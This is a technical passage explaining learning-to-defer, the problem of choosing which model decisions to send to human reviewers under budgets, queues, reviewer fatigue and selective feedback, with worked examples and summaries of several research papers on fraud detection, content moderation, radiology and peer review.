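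If the times are whole minutes, a program can also find the exact answer. It goes through the posts one by one and records the largest possible saving for each number of minutes. After A, the largest saving for ten minutes is 0.60. B doesn't change it, because A and B don't both fit in ten minutes. C raises it to 0.90, because B already saves 0.45 in the other five minutes. With 10,000 posts and 1,000 minutes, this takes about ten million steps, which a computer can do quickly. The problem is NP-hard because the number of steps depends on how precise the times are. With times in millionths of a minute, the same method would need about ten trillion steps.

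The same problem underlies Charusaie and Samadi's hardness result mentioned earlier, Theorem 3.1. There, a deterministic rule must treat all posts with the same features alike, and a kind's share of all posts takes the place of its review time. Suppose the budget is 10%, kind A makes up 6% of posts and has a gap of 0.50, and kinds B and C each make up 5% and have a gap of 0.45. Deferring A, which has the largest gap, leaves too little budget for B or C and saves $0.06 \times 0.50 = 0.030$ per post, but deferring B and C saves 0.045.

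The theorem covers 0-1 loss and a finite number of feature values. The difficulty comes from the mix of cases. Charusaie and Samadi contrast this with earlier hardness results for deferral, which arise because the search is limited to certain models, such as linear ones.

With many posts of each kind, however, the platform can use the fractional solution by deferring every post of kind A and a random four-fifths of kind B. This prevents an average of $0.030 + 0.018 = 0.048$ mistakes per post, which is 30 more per 10,000 posts than the best deterministic rule prevents. The earlier bound of $1/n$ on the gain from randomizing doesn't apply because many posts here have the same features.

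### Several reviewers with their own capacities

When reviewers have different strengths, a case has a different gap with each of them. Suppose two reviewers each have room for one case.

| Case | Gap with reviewer 1 | Gap with reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Taking the largest gap first gives P to reviewer 1 and leaves Q for reviewer 2, for a total saving of 0.35. Giving P to reviewer 2 and Q to reviewer 1 saves 0.53. The exchange step can't make this improvement, because both cases are already deferred and no case outside the set is better. The two reviewers have to trade cases. In larger teams, an improvement may require a trade between three or more reviewers at once.

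Write $g_{ij}$ for the gap of case $i$ with reviewer $j$, $k_j$ for the number of cases that reviewer $j$ can take, and $a_{ij} = 1$ if reviewer $j$ gets case $i$ and 0 if not. The *assignment problem* is to maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, g_{ij} \quad \text{subject to } \sum_i a_{ij} \le k_j \text{ for each reviewer and } \sum_j a_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for each case.}$$

Each reviewer now needs a separate cut-off $\tau_j$ in place of the single one. A case goes to the reviewer with the largest $g_{ij} - \tau_j$, or stays with the model if none of these differences is positive. In the example, we can use a cut-off of 0.10 for reviewer 1 and 0 for reviewer 2. The differences for P are then 0.20 with reviewer 1 and 0.28 with reviewer 2, and those for Q are 0.15 and 0.05, so P goes to reviewer 2 and Q goes to reviewer 1. This assignment is optimal because it saves 0.53, and no assignment can save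 more than the largest difference for each case plus the cut-off for reviewer 1's place, which is $0.28 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.53$.

Unlike the knapsack problem, the assignment problem is easy to solve exactly. When each reviewer handles one case, for example, the running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of cases. But if cases also need different amounts of review time, the problem becomes NP-hard again.

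Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, apply this approach to bank fraud. Their system, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an application to open an account is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that a particular analyst would decide a particular application correctly. It covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it needs only one analyst's decision on each training case.
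3. A solver assigns each batch of applications to the analysts and the classifier, given how many each analyst can take.

Only the third part uses the capacities, so a manager can change them every day without retraining anything. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on all cases, because they expect a jointly trained one to do badly when analysts are absent.

As printed, the objective minimises the total probability of correct decisions, but the text makes clear that they maximise it. They used a general-purpose solver from Google and found no significant improvement after 60 seconds. They warn that solution times for such problems can grow exponentially. But with a fixed number of cases per person, this is the ordinary assignment problem, and a specialised algorithm would find the best answer without needing a time limit. A general solver is useful if the organisation wants to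 add other constraints.

Unequal error costs cause a more serious problem. Alves and colleagues weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, which in their main setting is 1 for a fraudulent application and 0.057 for a legitimate one, so their models estimate weighted probabilities. These are enough to choose who should decide a single application, but not which of two applications should get the better analyst. An application with a 50% chance of fraud has an average weight of about 0.53, and one with a 5% chance has about 0.10. The same improvement in the weighted probability is therefore worth about five times as much on the first application, but the published objective counts both equally. Multiplying each application's weighted probabilities by its average weight would correct this.

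### The fraud-detection experiments

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic applications generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, and only these went to the classifier and the analysts. The nine analysts were simulated, with error rates that depended on the application's features and the alert model's score. The training data included about 2,900 decisions by each analyst.

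The team compared two alert models, which flagged 5% and 15% of legitimate applications, and three costs for a false alarm. For each of the six combinations, they ran 25 tests with different training data and capacities. The classifier and each analyst had to take about a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Next-best analyst | DeCCaF |
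|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The "next-best analyst" method, adapted from work by Verma and colleagues, fits a separate model to each analyst's decisions and gives each alert to the highest-scoring analyst who still has capacity. This is the same kind of greedy choice that gave P to reviewer 1 in the example. DeCCaF had a lower cost than this method in at least 76% of the tests in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it had a lower cost in 52% of the tests, which is no better than chance. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%.

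The results don't show how much of this came from the better assignment, because DeCCaF also uses a different model of the analysts. Running the solver on the separate models' scores would have separated the two effects. The predictions of analysts' accuracy were also poor in places. When false alarms carried the smallest penalty, both methods ranked analysts' correct and incorrect decisions worse than chance. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can still gain by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

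Since every assignment method had to send about 90% of alerts to analysts, the experiment compares ways of distributing work and doesn't show how many reviews are worthwhile. It is also weak evidence about real analysts, whose errors may be harder to predict than those of simulated analysts.

If optimal assignment gives the hardest alerts to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's measured accuracy will fall, which may affect their pay or promotion. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

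### Cases that arrive one at a time

A platform that decides each post on arrival can't use the exchange step, because the post with the larger gap may not exist yet. When it does arrive, the reviewer may already have spent the time on another post. The platform has at least three options:

- A *fixed cut-off* defers every post whose gap is above a set value. The platform chooses this value in advance to meet the budget on average.
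- A *daily top k* waits until the end of the day and then applies the sorted rule.
- An *adaptive cut-off* rises when the platform is using up its reviews too fast and falls when it is using them too slowly.

With 1,000 independent posts a day and $b = 0.05$, a fixed cut-off defers 50 posts a day on average. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 7$, so on about one day in seven it defers at least 58. If reviewers can't work overtime, the extra posts stay with the model. On days with fewer than 50 deferrals, reviewers have time left over, although many posts with positive gaps remain.

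Under a simple adaptive rule, the platform recalculates the cut-off after each post so that the share of posts above it equals the number of reviews left divided by the number of posts left. With 400 posts left, the platform should defer the top 7.5% of them if it has 30 reviews left, and the top 2.5% if it has ten.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, so that most are small and a few are large. The top 5% of gaps are then above 0.15 and average 0.20.

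| Rule | Average reviews per day | Mistakes prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, with overtime when needed | 50 | 10.00 |
| Fixed cut-off, stopping after 50 reviews | 47.3 | 9.45 |
| Best possible adaptive cut-off | Close to 50 | 9.85 |
| Daily top 50 | 50 | 9.97 |

The best adaptive cut-off defers a post if its gap exceeds the expected savings lost by having one fewer review for the rest of the day. It recovers most of what the fixed cut-off loses. Waiting for the whole day's posts adds only about 1% to the savings and delays every review.

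These figures assume that posts are independent and that the platform knows the distribution of gaps. Posts about the same news event often arrive together, so the number above a fixed cut-off would vary by more than seven, and adapting the cut-off would help more.

### Learning the gaps while spending the budget

Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, study a system that must learn how good the model and the human are while it is deferring cases. The system receives $T$ cases one at a time and can spend a total of $B$ on reviews. Each review costs between 0 and 1, and the cost may vary by case, so choosing the best cases in hindsight is again a knapsack problem. Reid and colleagues measure rewards instead of losses, so the gap is the human's expected reward minus the model's.

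Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It decides at random which of the first cases to defer, in order to collect some data.
2. For each later case, it estimates the model's reward, the human's reward and the cost of a review. It shifts every estimate in the favourable direction, and shifts it further when the data are scarce. This *optimism* leads it to try options that it knows little about.
3. It defers the case if the estimated gap exceeds the estimated cost multiplied by a price.
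4. It raises the price if the case cost more than the average budget per case, $B/T$, and lowers it if the case cost less.
5. It stops deferring when the budget is nearly gone.

The price is $T/B$ times a number that starts at 0.5. With a 5% budget, and if each review uses one unit of it, the price starts at $20 \times 0.5 = 10$. No true gap can exceed 1, so early on the algorithm defers only cases with a very large allowance for uncertainty.

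Reid and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the reward the algorithm loses compared with a benchmark policy that already knows everything the algorithm has to learn. The benchmark is the best fixed policy that meets the budget on average. When the budget is a fixed share of cases, they prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of $T$, so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero.

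This guarantee requires $B > \sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features and a budget to review 5% of cases, the condition requires about 64 million cases, which a platform with 10,000 posts a day would take 17 years to reach. Reid and colleagues caution that the condition gives only an order of magnitude. In their simulations with 20 features, 50,000 cases and a budget of 8,000, the algorithm came close to the benchmark, although the formula would require a budget of about 15,000.

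They also compared the new algorithm with a form of uncertainty ranking that is given the model's true expected reward on every case and uses the best possible cut-off. The algorithm was not much better than this ranking when the human was good exactly where the model was bad. It was clearly better when human and model performance were unrelated, partly because it had learned which reviews took little time.

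### Reviews that wait in a queue

A total budget doesn't account for delay. A team may have enough time to review all the deferred posts by midnight, but a harmful post can do most of its damage in the first hour. Lykouris and Weng therefore model the reviews as a queue. People see each post for only a limited time, and a review is useful only within that time.

Lykouris and Weng argue that platforms typically use two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm. The model removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps posts below the lower one and defers those in between. They object that the average harm of a kind of post doesn't show whether a review would help. Suppose every post of one kind is slightly harmful. The average is close to the borderline, but removing these posts is always right, so reviewing them achieves nothing. Suppose that in another kind, 70% of posts have a harm of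 1 and 30% have a benefit of 1. The average harm is 0.4, which is further from the borderline, but removing all of these posts is a mistake 30% of the time.

Their other objection is that fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are. The algorithm they propose, BACID, defers a post if

$$w \times r_k \times \ell_k > \text{number of posts of the same type already waiting}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the model's expected loss per period on posts of type $k$, $\ell_k$ is how long people will see the post, and $w$ is a weight. The cut-off rises as the queue grows. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how hard the type is to review.

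Lykouris and Weng prove that leaving every post to the model, or sending every post to reviewers, can have an average regret that grows in proportion to the longest post lifetime. The average regret of BACID grows at most with the square root of that lifetime. If posts stay visible four times as long, the bound for BACID doubles, while the regret of the two simple policies can quadruple. No deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth in the worst case. The result holds even if the numbers of posts and reviewers change over time.

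In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact cut-off for a simpler queue. A language model answers queries and gives each answer one of $K$ confidence levels, for example based on how many of several generated answers agree. The system then returns the answer or sends the query to experts. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each deferral, and each period a query waits.

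The best policy defers a query when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the *marginal cost of deferral*. This marginal cost is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one query to the queue, and it changes over time and with the backlog.

For the last query of the day, the formula is simple. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.10, each period of waiting costs 0.01, and the experts finish one query per period with probability 0.5. If $q$ queries are already waiting, the marginal cost is

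$$0.10 + 0.01 \times (2q + 1).$$

With an empty queue, the system should defer the query if the answer has more than an 11% chance of being wrong. With ten queries waiting, the chance must exceed 31%.

### When only deferred cases reveal the right answer

Many systems learn whether a decision was right only if a person reviews the case. Reid and colleagues assume more feedback. In one version of their problem, the system always learns how well the model did, as an investor can look up the later price of shares they didn't buy. In the other, it learns this whenever the model decides. However, a platform that leaves a post up may never find out whether that was right. In the models of Lykouris and Weng and of Saketos and colleagues, the right answer comes only from a review, after the case has waited in the queue.

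This *selective feedback* can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose a language model is right 60% of the time at one confidence level. The first five answers that experts check at that level have an 8% chance of all being correct. If all five are, a system that uses the plain average will estimate the accuracy at 100% and stop deferring such queries. It will then get no more labels at that level, so it can't detect the error.

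Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower bound on the model's accuracy instead of the average. The bound starts at zero, so the system initially treats every answer as wrong and defers it unless the queue is too long. With a horizon of 50,000 queries, five correct answers out of five raise the bound to only about 0.07, and raising it to 0.90 takes about 125 correct answers in a row.

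They call the algorithm KL-PBD and prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of queries if the accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the cut-offs. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of $KT$. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case. They measure regret against a benchmark that uses the true accuracies but faces the same queue. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions and a small Qwen model, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts always finished a query before the next one arrived. When experts were slower, taking it into account was essential for keeping regret low.

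Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone is not enough in their setting, because it accounts only for a review's effect on the current post. A label also helps the model decide whether to keep or remove later posts of the same type. Their learning algorithm therefore has a second queue for posts of types that the model can't yet classify confidently. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds at most one post at a time, so learning can't use up their time. The extra regret from having to learn shrinks with the square root of the number of periods.

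It also grows with the number of types, which is a problem when a type is a combination of many features. In a further version, posts with similar review times share a queue, and the algorithm estimates losses from features instead of separately for each type. The guarantee for this version does not depend on the number of types.

Like Lykouris and Weng, Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. Both algorithms will therefore overstate the gap wherever reviewers wrongly overrule the model. To correct for this, a platform could have a panel check a random sample of reviewed posts, then compare the corrected gap with the marginal cost of deferral.

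Neither paper deals with a team whose members have different strengths. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026) consider a stream of cases and a pool of experts that changes over time, with feedback only on the chosen decision. Over $T$ cases, their algorithm's regret grows with $T^{2/3}$ in general and with $\sqrt{T}$ under a condition that limits the noise. Halving the average regret per case therefore takes eight times as many cases in general and four times as many under that condition.

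## When a review's value depends on the other reviews or on the model's advice

The exchange argument holds only if the saving from each review does not depend on which other cases the organisation defers. But reviewers get tired, one review may settle several posts, and seeing the model's answer may change a reviewer's decision. Some of these effects only shorten the list of cases worth reviewing, while others change which cases should be reviewed first.

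### Fatigue that affects every case equally

Suppose that each review a person does in a day raises their expected loss by 0.02 on every case they review that day. With $k$ reviews, the loss rises by $0.02k$ on each of $k$ cases, so fatigue costs $0.02k^2$ in total. On the eight cases from earlier, the savings are:

| Reviews | Sum of the largest gaps | Cost of fatigue | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
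| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The loss from fatigue depends only on how many cases the person reviews. So for any number of reviews, it is still best to choose the cases with the largest gaps. But the person should now stop after four reviews instead of five.

The fourth review, of case E, reduces total loss by only 0.01. Case E has a gap of 0.15, but fatigue reduces it to 0.07, and reviewing E also raises the loss on each of the other three cases by 0.02. A manager who looks only at E's own result would estimate the benefit at 0.07, seven times the actual figure.

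Accuracy that depends on the time of day is even easier to handle. If reviewers do worse after lunch regardless of how many cases they have seen, the hour is one more feature, and each case has a fixed gap at that hour. If the team can also choose when to review each case, this becomes an assignment problem in which each hour is treated as a separate reviewer with its own capacity.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) studies fatigue that builds up with each deferral. The simulated reviewers improve during a short warm-up and then get worse along an S-shaped curve. Cases arrive one at a time, and the system learns by trial and error when to defer, given the reviewer's workload so far and a target for the share of cases deferred.

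In this simulation, the chance of a human error depends only on the workload, so any $k$ reviews have the same total human loss. If the whole batch were available at once, the best choice would be the $k$ cases with the highest model loss. The warm-up still affects where to stop. The first few reviews may add more loss than they remove but prepare the reviewer for later ones, so the organisation has to compare the total loss for every $k$ instead of stopping at the first review that doesn't reduce it.

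On four image datasets, the method was about 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate, averaged over all budgets, than the best method that ignored fatigue. When the method was trained for a specific pattern of fatigue, its lead was 5 points if reviewers' accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, but less than 1 point if their accuracy stayed above 80%. The value of tracking fatigue therefore depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

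### Fatigue that affects hard cases more

Suppose a tired reviewer makes twice as many mistakes on every kind of case. The human loss then rises most on the kinds of cases where it was already high.

| Case | Model loss | Human loss, fresh | Gap, fresh | Human loss, tired | Gap, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| H | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
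| E | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a budget of three reviews, a fresh reviewer should get B, C and H, but a tired one should get E instead of H. A ranking based on decisions reviewers made early in their shifts will be wrong by the end of the day.

The order of review also affects the expected loss. If the reviewer handles H while fresh and E while tired, the expected loss on the two is $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$. In the opposite order, it is $0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35$. The order makes no difference when fatigue raises the expected loss equally on all cases.

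Hard cases may also be more tiring to review. If so, the value of reviewing a case is its gap minus the harm that reviewing it does to later reviews, and a case with a large gap may rank lower. Zhang and colleagues assume that every case is equally tiring and acknowledge this as a limitation.

### What studies of people have found

Most of the measurements come from radiology. According to *Evaluation of the relationship between visual examination and loupes usage*, Krupinski and colleagues had radiologists look for bone fractures in 60 cases at the beginning and end of a working day, and the radiologists were less accurate at the end. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

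Zhang and colleagues take a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. If the decline was steady, each reading raised the miss rate by about 0.0012, far less than the 0.02 in the invented example. The simulated fatigue is also usually steeper than the radiologists' decline. On one dataset, the simulated reviewers' accuracy falls from a peak of 80–100% towards a floor of 40–50%.

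Evidence from records of ordinary work is less consistent. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report a null result in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. The study covered over 230,000 medical judgments, according to the magazine SUCCESS (2026). The journal, Communications Psychology (2025), reviewed the protocol before deciding whether to accept the study in principle, which leaves less room for selective reporting.

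*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of a long period of decision-making builds up. This isn't the same as a higher error rate, because someone may put less effort into a decision and still get it right.

Schedules may also hide the effects of fatigue. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that senior staff corrected slightly fewer emergency reports from the night shift than from the day shift, though the difference was not significant. The night shift produced about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day. The hospital also limited shifts to 12 hours and required 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. The comparison doesn't show how the same radiologists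 would perform with more work or less rest.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reviews conflicting results. In one study it covers, radiologists' errors occurred nearly nine hours into the shift on average. In another, the rate of major discrepancies in MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. That is a large relative increase, but under 0-1 loss it adds only 0.0008 to the human loss. A change that small would rarely reorder cases whose gaps differ by several hundredths, unless major errors carry a much larger loss than other errors.

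Reviewers who check the model's answers may also become less watchful when nearly all the answers are right. Adding cases the model usually gets right would then make reviewers worse on the rest of the queue. If two cases have the same gap, it would be better to review the one the model is more likely to get wrong. These studies compare hours, shifts and workloads, so they don't show how large this effect is.

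### Deferral rules that follow the reviewer's performance

Mou and colleagues designed a deferral rule that accounts for a case's position in the session and whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right. They tested it on data from people who had each labelled 200 photographs. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks but were over 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. Some of these declines may be due to chance. Someone who is right 90% of the time throughout has a little under a 1% chance of such a drop, so a large dataset will contain a few.

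For three annotators, the researchers trained the rule on simulated decisions that matched how each person's accuracy changed over the session, then tested it by replaying that person's actual answers. The combined system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored time, though the third gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The accuracy curves used in training came from the same answers, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern would recur in a person's next session.

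Most of the gain came from the learned pattern over the session. In the simulated version of the test, withholding all feedback on the reviewer's decisions lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern. But selective feedback is a problem here too, because a system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no data on whether they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

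### Reviews that settle other cases

One review may correct several decisions. Suppose posts A and A′ are near-duplicates with a gap of 0.30 each, and the platform applies the reviewer's decision on either post to both. An unrelated post, B, has a gap of 0.25. With two reviews, the sorted rule picks A and A′ and saves 0.60, but the second review adds nothing. Reviewing A and B instead saves $0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85$.

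If each post belongs to only one group of duplicates, the platform can treat each group as a single case. The group's gap is the sum of the gaps of its posts, here 0.60, and one review settles the whole group. The original proof then applies to groups instead of posts.

Overlapping groups are harder. A post may share an image with some posts and a caption with others, and a decision on it may help to settle both sets. Write $V(S)$ for the total saving from reviewing the set $S$. Reviews have *diminishing returns* if a review never saves more when added to a larger set:

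$$V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \ge V(T \cup \{i\}) - V(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T.$$

In the example, reviewing A′ first saves 0.60, but reviewing it after A saves nothing. A ranking made at the start can't reflect this change. *Greedy selection* works as follows:

1. It calculates how much each remaining review would add to the total saving.
2. It chooses the review that would add the most.
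3. It recalculates the savings, given the reviews already chosen, and repeats until the budget runs out or no review would add anything.

With two reviews, it chooses A or A′ first, finds that the other duplicate is now worth nothing, and then chooses B.

Under diminishing returns, a case's saving can only fall as more cases are chosen, so an old figure is an upper limit. A program can therefore recalculate only the saving for the case at the top of the list, and choose that case if its new saving is at least as large as the old figure for the next one.

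Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose the budget allows two reviews and six posts each have a gap of 0.10. Reviewing X settles posts 1, 2, 4 and 5, reviewing Y settles 1, 2 and 3, and reviewing Z settles 4, 5 and 6. Greedy selection starts with X, which saves 0.40, and then gains only 0.10 from Y or Z, for a total of 0.50. Reviewing Y and Z instead saves 0.60.

There is a limit to how far it can fall short if extra reviews never reduce the total saving. Let $V^*$ be the saving from the best set of $k$ reviews. At any stage, adding that whole set to the current one would bring the total to at least $V^*$. By diminishing returns, at least one review in it would by itself close $1/k$ of the remaining shortfall, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ choices, the shortfall is therefore at most

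$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k V^* < 0.37\,V^*.$$

Greedy selection therefore always achieves at least 63% of the best possible saving. With two reviews, it achieves at least 75%, and in the example it achieves 83%.

This guarantee fails if reviews are worth more together than separately. Reviewing any one of the ten copies of the threatening post mentioned earlier looks worthless at first, so greedy selection may never start on them. The platform can instead treat the ten copies as one item that takes ten reviews, which turns the choice into a knapsack problem.

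### When the reviewer sees the model's answer

So far, the reviewer's decision has replaced the model's. If the reviewer sees the model's answer first, the relevant human loss is the loss of the final decision, whose expected value on case $i$ is $F_i$. The gap becomes $M_i - F_i$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged as long as $F_i$ doesn't depend on which other cases are deferred.

The model's advice may change the ranking a lot. On case D, the model errs with probability 0.50 and the reviewer with probability 0.55, so D should stay with the model. If seeing the model's answer lowers the reviewer's error probability to 0.35, the gap is 0.15, and D is as worthwhile to review as E. Past decisions that reviewers made without advice don't show this effect, so the platform has to estimate $F_i$ from decisions that reviewers made with the same information on the screen.

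Advice can also make reviewers less useful. Suppose that a reviewer copies the model's answer in a share $a$ of reviews, regardless of the case, and otherwise decides independently. The gap is then

$$M_i - \big(aM_i + (1-a)H_i\big) = (1-a)(M_i - H_i).$$

If $a = 0.5$, every gap is half as large and the order stays the same. But if a review costs 0.10, only the first two of the eight cases are clearly worth reviewing, instead of the first four. The order may also change if the reviewer copies more often when the model sounds confident, because the gaps shrink most on cases where the model is confidently wrong.

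### Asking for information instead of a decision

Choosing either the model's prediction or the human's can leave useful information from the other unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which two yes-or-no features together determine which of four equally likely labels is correct. The model gets only the first feature, which might summarise a patient's vital signs, and the human gets only the second, which might come from the patient's account of their history. Each can rule out two labels but has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time.

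The gap is zero on every case, so no deferral rule that uses the model's feature can raise accuracy above 50%. Even an oracle that picked the correct answer whenever the model or the human had it would reach only 75% if the two guessed independently. A model that receives both features is always right.

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative *learning to ask*. An ordinary model $m(x)$ decides most cases. For the others, the system asks a human for input $h$, which could be a diagnosis, a degree of certainty or a test result, and gives it to an *enriched* model $m^+(x, h)$. Theorem 1 states that, for fixed models, the system should ask when

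$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m(x), y) \,\big|\, x\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m^+(x,h), y) \,\big|\, x\big] > \tau.$$

This is the threshold rule with the enriched model's loss in place of the human's, and the budget sets the cut-off $\tau$ as before. An enriched model that makes the best possible use of the human's input never has a negative gap, because it can always ignore that input. A model trained on limited data may still do worse with the input than without it.

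The theorem needs its continuity assumption to rule out ties at the cut-off. In the paper's example, every case ties because asking raises accuracy by 0.50 on each. With a budget below 100%, the system therefore has to choose at random which cases to ask about, as the complete threshold rule does.

The researchers trained the models either all together or with the enriched model first. On synthetic data where the model and a simulated expert saw different features, both versions clearly beat deferral when the budget allowed expert input on more than half the cases. The jointly trained version did better at every budget. The other version did worse than deferral at budgets of about 30% of cases or less, because it had learned to rely too heavily on the expert.

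Another experiment used about 4,400 chest X-rays, with at least three physicians checking each one for four conditions. When the expert gave only a healthy-or-not answer, asking did no better than deferring. When the enriched model received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral. The gain was largest when the system could ask about 90% of the X-rays.

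The comparison favours asking, because these shares combine the judgments of at least three physicians, while the deferral system received one simulated answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from consulting more people. A hospital that pays for each physician's opinion should compare the two systems using the same number of opinions.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A system that asks for information can also choose what to ask. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study this choice in peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?*. A language model scores a paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and people then assess only some of those aspects. The task is to predict the average overall score the paper's reviewers gave.

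Write $A$ for the AI's assessments, $H_S$ for the human assessments of the aspects in $S$, and $y$ for the overall score. Under squared error, the loss of the best prediction is the variance that remains, so asking about $S$ saves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid A)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid A, H_S)\big].$$

This is also a loss gap, averaged over papers, with questions in place of cases. In a linear model with a single numerical score for each aspect, asking about aspect $j$ alone saves $\beta_j^2 v_j$, where $v_j$ is the variance in the human score that the AI's assessments can't predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly this unpredictable part affects the overall score. If $\beta_j = 1$ and $v_j = 0.04$ for originality, asking about it saves 0.04. If $\beta_j = 0.5$ and $v_j = 0.09$ for clarity, asking saves only about 0.02, even though the AI predicts human clarity scores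 less well.

A large disagreement between the AI and people isn't enough reason to ask a person. If the AI's clarity score is always 0.2 too high, the system can subtract 0.2 without asking anyone.

Human answers may also overlap, as duplicate posts do. Once a reviewer has assessed a paper's evidence, their view of its experiments may add little. Tan and colleagues therefore compared ranking aspects individually with scoring whole sets. A program can check every set, since there are only 120 ways to choose three aspects from ten. The two methods gave nearly the same accuracy on their data.

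They tested the rules on 3,408 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021. When they asked GPT-5-mini, a small and inexpensive model, for an overall score from 1 to 10, its average error was about 1.87 points. A regression on its scores for separate aspects reduced the error to about 0.70. Adding human assessments of three aspects reduced it to 0.475, slightly better than the 0.481 from using all ten human assessments without the AI. Choosing aspects at random, or choosing those where the AI was likely to disagree most with people, did substantially worse.

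With three questions, the one-at-a-time ranking chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper. A fixed list of those aspects did just as well, so on these data the method helped by finding the list. The results did not show any benefit from asking different questions about different papers.

In this study, a language model extracted the human assessments from existing reviews, so nobody answered new questions. The target was the scores in those same reviews. A stricter test took the assessments from one reviewer and the target from the others. In that test, answers to two questions gave 86–94% of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 92–96% in the main test.

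The study also doesn't show how much time reviewers would save. Tan and colleagues point out that reading a paper takes about the same time however many questions follow. Asking three questions about one paper may take much less work than asking one question about each of three papers, so a budget that counts only questions would misrepresent the reviewers' workload.

The rule never chose ethics when questions were scarce, because only 1.6–3.8% of reviews discussed it, which left little variation to predict. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which aspects people must always assess. Always asking about ethics took one extra question and changed the average error by at most 0.0071 points. Tan and colleagues also recommend collecting the human's assessment before showing the AI's reasoning, so that the reviewer doesn't just repeat it.
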